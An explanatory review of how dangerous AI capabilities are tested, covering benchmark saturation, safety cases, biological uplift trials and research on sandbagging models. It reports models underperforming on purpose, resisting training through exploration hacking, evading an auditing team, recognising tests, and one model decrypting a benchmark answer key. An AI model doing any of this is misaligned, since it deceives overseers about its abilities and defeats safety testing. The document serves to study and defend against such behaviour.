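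But a test can also leave out something that would help an attacker. A real attacker can look for a weak point the testers did not include, or give the hardest step to a skilled accomplice. A model that does half of a job well may fail a test of the whole job and still be very useful to someone who can do the other half.

The choice of tasks can greatly change a model's result. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to chance.

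Testers also have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genetic data might spot biological threats that people have missed. Repeating existing tests, however often, would not reveal this ability. They also point out that a model with parts of a dangerous skill might pick up the rest from material a user supplies, so testing each part separately could make the model seem safer than it is.

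### When a model passes everything

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. A saturated test still shows that these models have at least a certain level of ability, but not how far above that level they are, so a developer cannot use it to rule out more dangerous capabilities.

METR estimates how long a human expert would take to do each task, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success changes with task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. To estimate that length reliably, METR needs enough tasks that are shorter and longer than it, including long ones that the model fails.

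By January 2026, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy". A developer that had planned to add safeguards at 24 hours could not have told from this result whether the model was at less than a quarter of that level or nearly three times that level.

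Results also began to depend more on the choice of statistical method. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected those for earlier models less. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on its abilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on past trends, a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it saw during testing, such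 as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. The judgement may well have been right, but the test results alone could not have supported it.

In September, METR used five tasks over ten business days to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development (METR, 2026). METR did not try to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

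In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The longer tasks were needed because models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete work that takes a person about a week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

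In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but METR describes the performance of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and that of models a year earlier as "clearly below" it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

The problem is likely to persist, partly because tasks whose answers a computer can check are the easiest for developers to train models on and for testers to score. Tests built from these tasks therefore tend to saturate first, and the tests that remain need more human work. Timing three experts on a single month-long task would take three months of skilled labour, and if the experts disagree about whether the result is any good, the score will also be noisy.

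The trend in AI capabilities may be easier to measure than the level of a particular model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time of AI's time horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed attempts by people raised the time horizons of individual models by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used stronger experts on harder tasks, which could change the trend as well, but the blogger could not test for this. A developer can use a stable trend to plan, but needs to know a particular model's level to decide whether it has crossed a threshold.

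### What developers can say in reply

Developers need good enough evidence to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, which doesn't require proving that it lacks every dangerous ability under every conceivable setup. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe. In one kind, the inability argument, the developer argues that a model could not cause a certain harm even if it had no safeguards.

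The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment that can support an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In the simplest, a developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model is weaker in every area, it is probably safe too. This works well for small models, but a company's most capable model has no stronger predecessor to compare it with.

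A developer can also look for a bottleneck, a step that an attacker could not complete without more help than the model can give. If novices cannot make a biological weapon without laboratory skills, and the model cannot give them those skills, it does not matter how well it answers questions about viruses. The developer then needs a convincing negative result on only one necessary step. Testing more than one bottleneck gives stronger evidence. If the model had two necessary abilities, and the test for each had an independent 20% chance of missing it, both tests would miss only 4% of the time. However, a weak scaffold could easily cause both tests to miss, and experts may be wrong about which steps are necessary.

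When no clear bottleneck remains, a developer can simulate large parts of an attack, with and without the model. This is slow and expensive, but the developer does not have to guess which single step would stop an attacker.

Testers also have advantages over most attackers. They can use the helpful-only version and train it further on the dangerous task, while ordinary users of a hosted model have to get around its safeguards. If experts with this access spend weeks trying to get useful help and fail, an amateur with the public version will probably fail too.

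A developer can allow for capabilities that testers miss by acting before a model reaches the danger level. Davidson and colleagues recommend this margin, which they call a "safety buffer", because later techniques may make a model more capable. Suppose a developer thinks a model would become dangerous if it could complete 60% of a set of simulated attacks. If the developer expects better elicitation to add at most 20 percentage points, and further training to add at most 10 before the next test, it should add safeguards once the model reaches 30%. The margin can be smaller if tests are frequent, because the model has less time to improve unnoticed.

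When a negative result is too weak to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, the developer's best response is to add safeguards as though it had. The Frontier Model Forum lists such precautionary safeguards, along with further testing, as options for a model that can overcome the bottlenecks experts have identified. A saturated test, which can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, is then inconvenient but not necessarily dangerous, because the developer adds the safeguards anyway.

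### Where these arguments hold

Barnett and Thiergart wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. They agreed that tests could in principle show that a model adds little to the risk of human misuse, if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. But they thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 would miss important threats or fail to bring out a model's full ability.

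A failed test may not, on its own, be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but some failures are stronger evidence than others. A model that cannot write a working ten-line program under any setup is very unlikely to be able to take over a bank's computers. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, had already exploited some of the flaws in CyberSecEval 2 before its score jumped. A negative result is strongest when the model also fails much easier versions of the task, several independent teams have tried to improve its performance, and better setups no longer improve its results. It is weak when the model almost succeeds, or when only one team worked on the test for a few days.

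The same example shows how a safety margin can be too small. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 66 percentage points when researchers changed the scaffold, far more than the 20 points that the developer in the example above allowed for elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart also question whether milder abilities will appear first and serve as a warning. The gap between the milder ability and the dangerous one may be smaller than the developer expected, so that a model gains both between two tests. Some other improvement could also produce both at once. A developer can base its margin on past experience, but it cannot prove that the margin will cover the next unexpected gain.

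The developers' case is most convincing for a model that stays on the company's own servers and for attackers with little skill or money. It weakens if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or if the developer publishes them. Attackers could then train and modify the model much as the testers did, and if they found a better technique, the developer could no longer respond by adding safeguards. Governments with large budgets and secret expertise may also be better than any company's testers at bringing out certain abilities. Barnett and Thiergart note that such attackers might not bother with a model that offers them little they can't already do. This changes once a model exceeds human ability or makes an attack much cheaper to carry out at scale.

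Precautionary safeguards help in more of these cases, but the developer then has to show that the safeguards work. If testers try 100 ways to get around a safeguard and all of them fail, the same statistical limits apply as before, and a new method of attack can invalidate the result. Safeguards against outside users also do little about automated AI research, because the main user of that ability may be the developer itself.

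Testing gives the least assurance about a model that might act against its developer's wishes. For misuse, testers only have to find what human attackers could find, but a model acting on its own might use abilities that no person had managed to bring out. A test before release can prevent misuse by the public, but it may come too late to prevent a loss of control, which Barnett and Thiergart warn could result from training or internal use. Testers' upper bounds on a model's abilities also assume that it does its best on the test, so they would mean very little if it deliberately underperformed.

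## Experiments with models that hide their abilities

A low test score looks the same whether a model cannot do the task or is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so testers cannot find out how often their methods miss what a model can do.

In these experiments, researchers build a model that has an ability it does not show. They then try to bring the ability out, or ask colleagues who don't know how they built the model to find it. Because the builders know the right answer, they can count both the hidden abilities that testers miss and the false alarms.

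### How researchers hide an ability

The simplest method is to tell a model to do badly. Teun van der Weij and colleagues did this in the 2024 paper that defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. In one of their experiments, as described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper sceptical of research on scheming AI, they told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model complied, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. Van der Weij and colleagues also showed that prompting or fine-tuning could make a model do worse on particular tests while its general performance stayed the same.

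Anyone who can read the prompt can spot an instruction to hide an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues instead trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion. Testers without the password saw only the weak performance, while the researchers could use the password to confirm that the model still had the skill.

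### Training on correct examples

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Fine-tuning on correct answers worked very well. For programming, math and finding mistakes in code, one worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

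Examples from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. But examples from a subject in which the model had never hidden its abilities did not help much.

The examples also had to be good. Fine-tuning on examples from a weaker model that was often wrong recovered only part of the hidden ability, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. The problem would be worse for an ability that exceeds any person's, because nobody could write good examples of it.

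Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models in 2025. They tried putting solved examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, and fine-tuning it on the task. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

If testers can recognise a good answer but cannot write one, they can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version by Greenblatt and colleagues, the locked model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and then repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and finding mistakes. The method did much worse on math, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never solved a problem, which left few successes to train on.

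A model could exploit this weakness by avoiding good answers during training, a strategy known as exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to do this. Its code passed about 65% of checks in ordinary use, but only about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety test. Reinforcement learning did not raise the lower score in the versions trained most strongly to underperform. On a test of hazardous biology knowledge, the model got worse at questions labelled as an evaluation while it improved on similar questions without the label.

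Fine-tuning on correct examples still worked. About 100 training steps restored the model's full programming performance, and ten steps were enough on the biology test, for which the researchers had prepared 2,560 examples. The programming examples came from a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers filtered out its poor answers. So testers may not need an expert to write every example if a weaker model sometimes succeeds and they can tell when it has.

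Jang and colleagues also found that models were less able to resist training on tasks that gave partial credit than on multiple-choice questions, because some of their deliberately poor answers still scored better than others. When the researchers told a model to underperform but didn't train it to, reinforcement learning restored its performance on one programming test within 100 steps.

### Adding noise to the model

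Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a method that needs no examples. They added small random numbers to a model's weights and ran the test again. This should make an ordinary model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may damage whatever causes the underperformance before it damages the ability itself, so the score goes up. They measured this with an improvement ratio,

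φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any level of noise. For each test they tried five random patterns of noise at about 100 strengths, which makes roughly 500 runs.

| Model | Test | Ratio when trying to do well | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | School science | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Mistral 7B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
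| Phi-3 medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, password-locked | School math | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Tice and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these ratios alone. It distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones with an average accuracy of 96.2% on models they had left out of its training.

Some of the largest ratios probably overstate how much ability came back. Phi-3 medium's ratio of 10.29 means it scored below 10% without noise, far less than the 25% it would get by guessing on four-option questions. If noise only made it guess at random, its ratio would still be at least 2.5. Guessing cannot explain the gains in school math, where the model has to work out a number.

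Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on their own models. Moderate noise improved the sandbagging model's programming score, but stronger noise ruined it. Without the trigger, the same model only got worse as noise was added. Tice and colleagues had warned that the effect might be weaker on harder tasks, because noise could destroy a fragile skill before revealing it.

### The UK auditing game

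The researchers in these studies were mostly testing models they had built themselves, so they knew what was hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder trial set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people trained five models, some of which were sandbagging, and tried to make them hard to tell apart. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them.

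The red team gave some models odd behaviors to cause false alarms. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to every model that wasn't. Taylor and colleagues think this rule probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate before training | Estimate after training |
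|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, so it did worse than flipping coins would have done on average. At the end of the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model it would be confident deploying.

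Reading the models' answers had misled the team. Cedar imitated a real, weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked natural. Yew was a weak model, but the team expected more of it and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Changing the prompt helped little, because models that weren't sandbagging often improved as much as those that were. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the team had identified one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

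Looking inside the models worked somewhat better. The blue team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise deception. The probes pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, which caused false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also cites evidence that probes behave differently from model to model and are unreliable at recognising new types of deception.

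Training on correct examples was again the most useful method. One example from each test was enough to restore Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try this on hacking challenges, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Examples from other tests also unlocked Cedar's abilities, which it was sandbagging broadly, but not Oak's. Testers therefore cannot rely on harmless tasks to unlock a dangerous ability that a model hides selectively.

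Fine-tuning also improved models that weren't hiding anything. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on a set of very hard science questions by 10 points, and the team continued to suspect it of hiding its abilities. Oak gained about 35 points, much more than the 13 it was hiding, so the method can teach a model something new as well as recover what it already knew. The clearest case was tic-tac-toe, where most models rose to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

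Two other methods did worse than earlier studies had suggested. When the institute added noise after the game, the average improvement ratio was 1.09 where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it was not, a difference too small to rely on. The institute had seen ratios of about 2 in models it had only instructed to underperform, and most of Tice and colleagues' sandbagging models were of that kind. Training the models to stop refusing, which had unlocked hidden abilities in earlier work, brought no improvement. Developers measure dangerous capabilities with helpful-only models, which are trained not to refuse, but such a model may still be sandbagging.

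The institute studied only ten models across the two games, with one blue team, so the results do not give a reliable rate of detection. The red team could also design its models to defeat the blue team. Still, the results show an important difference between removing sandbagging and detecting it. A developer deciding on safeguards mainly needs to know what the model can do after fine-tuning, and can accept that some of the gain may come from new learning. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on examples from the test itself.

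The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that detection is still useful, because a model that hides one ability may be deceptive in other ways. The institute also notes that perfect examples are hard to write for open-ended work such as research, and that the most promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get.

### Patterns in wrong answers

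An easier approach is to look for suspicious patterns in the answers, as psychologists do when they suspect that a patient is faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is below one in a thousand, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

This does not work well on language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B chose option E or F in about 58% of its answers. A tester could look for that pattern, but a more capable model could imitate both a normal spread of answers and a believable score. Cedar got past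 the blue team similarly, by making the mistakes a weaker model would make.

### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

To sandbag only on dangerous-capability tests, a model has to recognise them, an ability called evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), researchers first measured this ability systematically in 2025 by asking models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models could often tell, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also begun to reason, unprompted, about whether it was in an alignment test.

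A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe of the internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary user prompts. Given one of each, the best probes picked the test prompt more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the probe's reading of a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

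The measurements of awareness are unreliable. Heidari and colleagues had another AI model grade the answers for signs of awareness, from 0 to 3. Among the trained versions of one family of models, about 3% to 6% of answers scored above zero. When the grader used a scale from 0 to 100 on the same answers, 57% to 67% scored above zero. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 open models and found that different measures of awareness were only weakly related. Models often seemed to be recognising the format of a benchmark, which is easy because few users send chatbots multiple-choice questions.

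There is good evidence that models can behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of their own values on their answers. Heidari and colleagues cite a study in which this awareness made one model refuse more often, though another study found little effect on open reasoning models. They also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

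These results are about how a model tends to behave. Much less is known about how being watched affects capability scores, and a model that behaves better when watched may still answer a chemistry question as well as it can. Heidari and colleagues cite research in which models were more sensitive to signs of a safety test than to signs of a capability test.

Awareness of being tested can also raise a score. Heidari and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find an answer on BrowseComp, a test of web research, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Over 1,266 problems, it succeeded twice and failed in another 16 attempts. The two successes added less than 0.2 percentage points to its score.

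A direct way to measure the effect is to ask a model the same harmless questions with and without a label describing them as a test of dangerous capabilities. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses this design, but its instructions also tell the model to score low on such tests. A lower score on the labelled questions would therefore show that the model can underperform when told to, but not whether it would ever decide to do so on its own.

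### Whether models sandbag without being told to

Models have underperformed without being told to, in situations that researchers designed to give them a reason. In a 2024 study by Alexander Meinke and colleagues, a model had the goal of advancing mathematics research and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts that the model's score fell and that it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Tice and colleagues add that Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed even when the researchers had given it no goal to protect.

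Tice and colleagues built a similar test for Mistral Large. The prompt encouraged the model to do its best, but the files it read included a developer's note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. The model solved about two-thirds of 30 school math problems. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30, and their reasoning did not mention the note.

Jang and colleagues looked for such behaviour in leading models by varying how much they told the models about their training. With little information, most models answered biology questions honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid revealing something dangerous. Deliberately giving wrong answers for this reason is sandbagging with a harmless motive, but it would still lower the score on a dangerous-capability test. When the prompt also supplied a reason and a strategy for underperforming, accuracy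 fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In another version, 12 models found information about their training in files. An AI judge classified 17.9% of the responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. Many models reasoned about their training without acting on it, and the researchers concluded that current models do not naturally tend to carry out such a plan.

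None of these studies found a model hiding an ability in a developer's real safety tests. This is only modest reassurance, because a model that hid an ability as well as Cedar did would probably look like one that lacked it.

Researchers also don't know how well planted sandbagging represents real sandbagging. An ability that they hide with a little extra training may be unusually easy to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models, those that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though the number was still small. A more serious worry is that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging could perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and keep underperforming elsewhere, a strategy that password-locked models don't have.

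In other ways, real sandbagging could be easier to catch. Cedar learned when and how to underperform in training, while a model acting on its own would have to work this out, probably in reasoning that testers could read. Jang and colleagues' models reasoned openly about underperforming, and an AI monitor could reliably identify them. Even when the monitor saw only final answers, it rated these models' answers as much more suspicious than those of weaker models that were really trying.

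A model could also sandbag without planning to. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a developer might cause this by accident, by trying and failing to remove dangerous knowledge or by training a model in a way that stops it from openly refusing but leaves it giving poor answers. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail an outsider's tests. Password-locked models closely resemble that last case and reasonably resemble the accidental ones. They are a much weaker guide to a model that understands the testers' aims and changes its behaviour in response.

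## Trials of how much a model helps people do harm

Even when a test measures a model's full ability, the model may be little help to the person using it. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts write such questions in technical language, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the advice by hand.

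Researchers use randomised trials to measure uplift, the practical help a model gives people. They randomly assign participants to a control group that can use the internet or a group that can also use the model. Everyone attempts the same task, which is either a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one or a plan on paper. Experts then grade the results, ideally without knowing which group they came from. If 5% of the control group succeeds and 10% of the other group does, the model has doubled the success rate.

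For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials about what goes wrong. Trial participants know whether they have the model, and their expectations of AI can affect how they work. People in the control group can use a chatbot at home. Students and professionals have to stand in for attackers, whose motives may be quite different. Each trial covers only a few of the ways to cause harm.

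### The first trials

Two trials from January 2024 found little or no effect. In RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played malicious groups planning a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists the RAND trial with 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a difference at least as large would appear 64% of the time even if the models had no effect.

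OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, who worked alone. GPT-4 improved their accuracy mildly at most, and the effect was too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a dispute over OpenAI's use of a stricter standard for statistical significance. Researchers use stricter standards when they make many comparisons, because a few will look significant by chance, but this also makes real effects easier to miss. Walsh adds that the trial measured whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything.

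### Anthropic's trials

By 2025, the effects on written plans had become much larger. In Anthropic's trial of its Claude 4 models, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

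In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by asking biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly fewer than the six people in the control group, while the ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as the threshold for a notable capability. No participant wrote a complete protocol.

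In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures. The newer model, Opus 4.6, was probably not worse at this task. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to do 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three, and with about ten people in a group, one or two weak participants can shift the average. A difference of about one failure is therefore weak evidence that one model is more helpful than another.

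Anthropic also gave ten biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices and reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with model access also beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although the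 experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The assignment was not fully random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. This probably can't explain such a large effect. A more important limitation is that most of the tasks were benchmark questions, so the trial shows that people can get good answers from a model but not that they can use those answers in a laboratory. The models alone often did better than the people using them, which suggests that many participants used the models poorly.

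Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial at the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Staff who graded the samples did not know who had produced them.

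Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial did show signs of smaller benefits. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

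One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice also contributed. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Using their laboratory notebooks, the reanalysis found that only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implied.

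Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, repeating the trial with current models could well find more uplift. A lack of practical skill would still stop some people, but it is a less dependable barrier than the headline result suggested.

### How many people a trial needs

Rare successes are a serious problem for these trials. Suppose that 5% of people succeed with the internet and a model doubles this to 10%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

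n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 if researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The first term is then about 7.85, the second is 0.1375, and the divisor is 0.0025. The trial therefore needs about 432 people in each group, or 864 in total.

| Success with the internet alone | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
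|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 432 |
| 5% | 15% | about 138 |
| 5% | 20% | about 73 |
| 5% | 25% | about 47 |

Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 people in each group because the researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The tasks proved much harder, and only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. The null result therefore leaves a doubling quite possible, but it is strong evidence against a fivefold increase. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

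A trial with ten people in each group could hardly detect a doubling of the success rate. If nobody in the control group succeeded, at least five of the ten people with the model would have to succeed for the usual exact test to find a significant difference. If their true success rate were 10%, five or more would succeed in about one in 600 trials.

Anthropic can learn something from groups this small because it grades each plan on many points, so even participants who fail provide information. About 17 people in each group are enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation in average scores, which is a large effect. But someone who scores better on a written plan may be no more likely to succeed in a laboratory.

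Some researchers think testing for statistical significance is the wrong aim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends describing in detail how a model changes the way people work. This is a good way to learn where a model helps, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also needs to know how much it helps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, recommends that developers state what a small trial did and did not have the statistical power to show. Otherwise, readers can easily take a trial that was too small to detect an effect as evidence that the model is safe.

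### Trials take longer than releases allow

METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the Active Site trial, notes that companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and partners got access six weeks later. Active Site's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, and the whole project occupied four people for more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, but METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

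The models available to participants changed during the trial. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. By the time the results came out in February 2026, developers had already replaced the models that the trial tested. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview six days later.

Trials that last a few days fit the release schedule better, but Anthropic still had to run its trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot. It used automated tests to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model. Outsiders who use the public version of a model have less control over which version they test. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a cybersecurity study began refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

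### Judging a new model without a new trial

Developers therefore usually infer a new model's risk from its test scores and what they know about earlier models, rather than recruiting new participants each time. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed.

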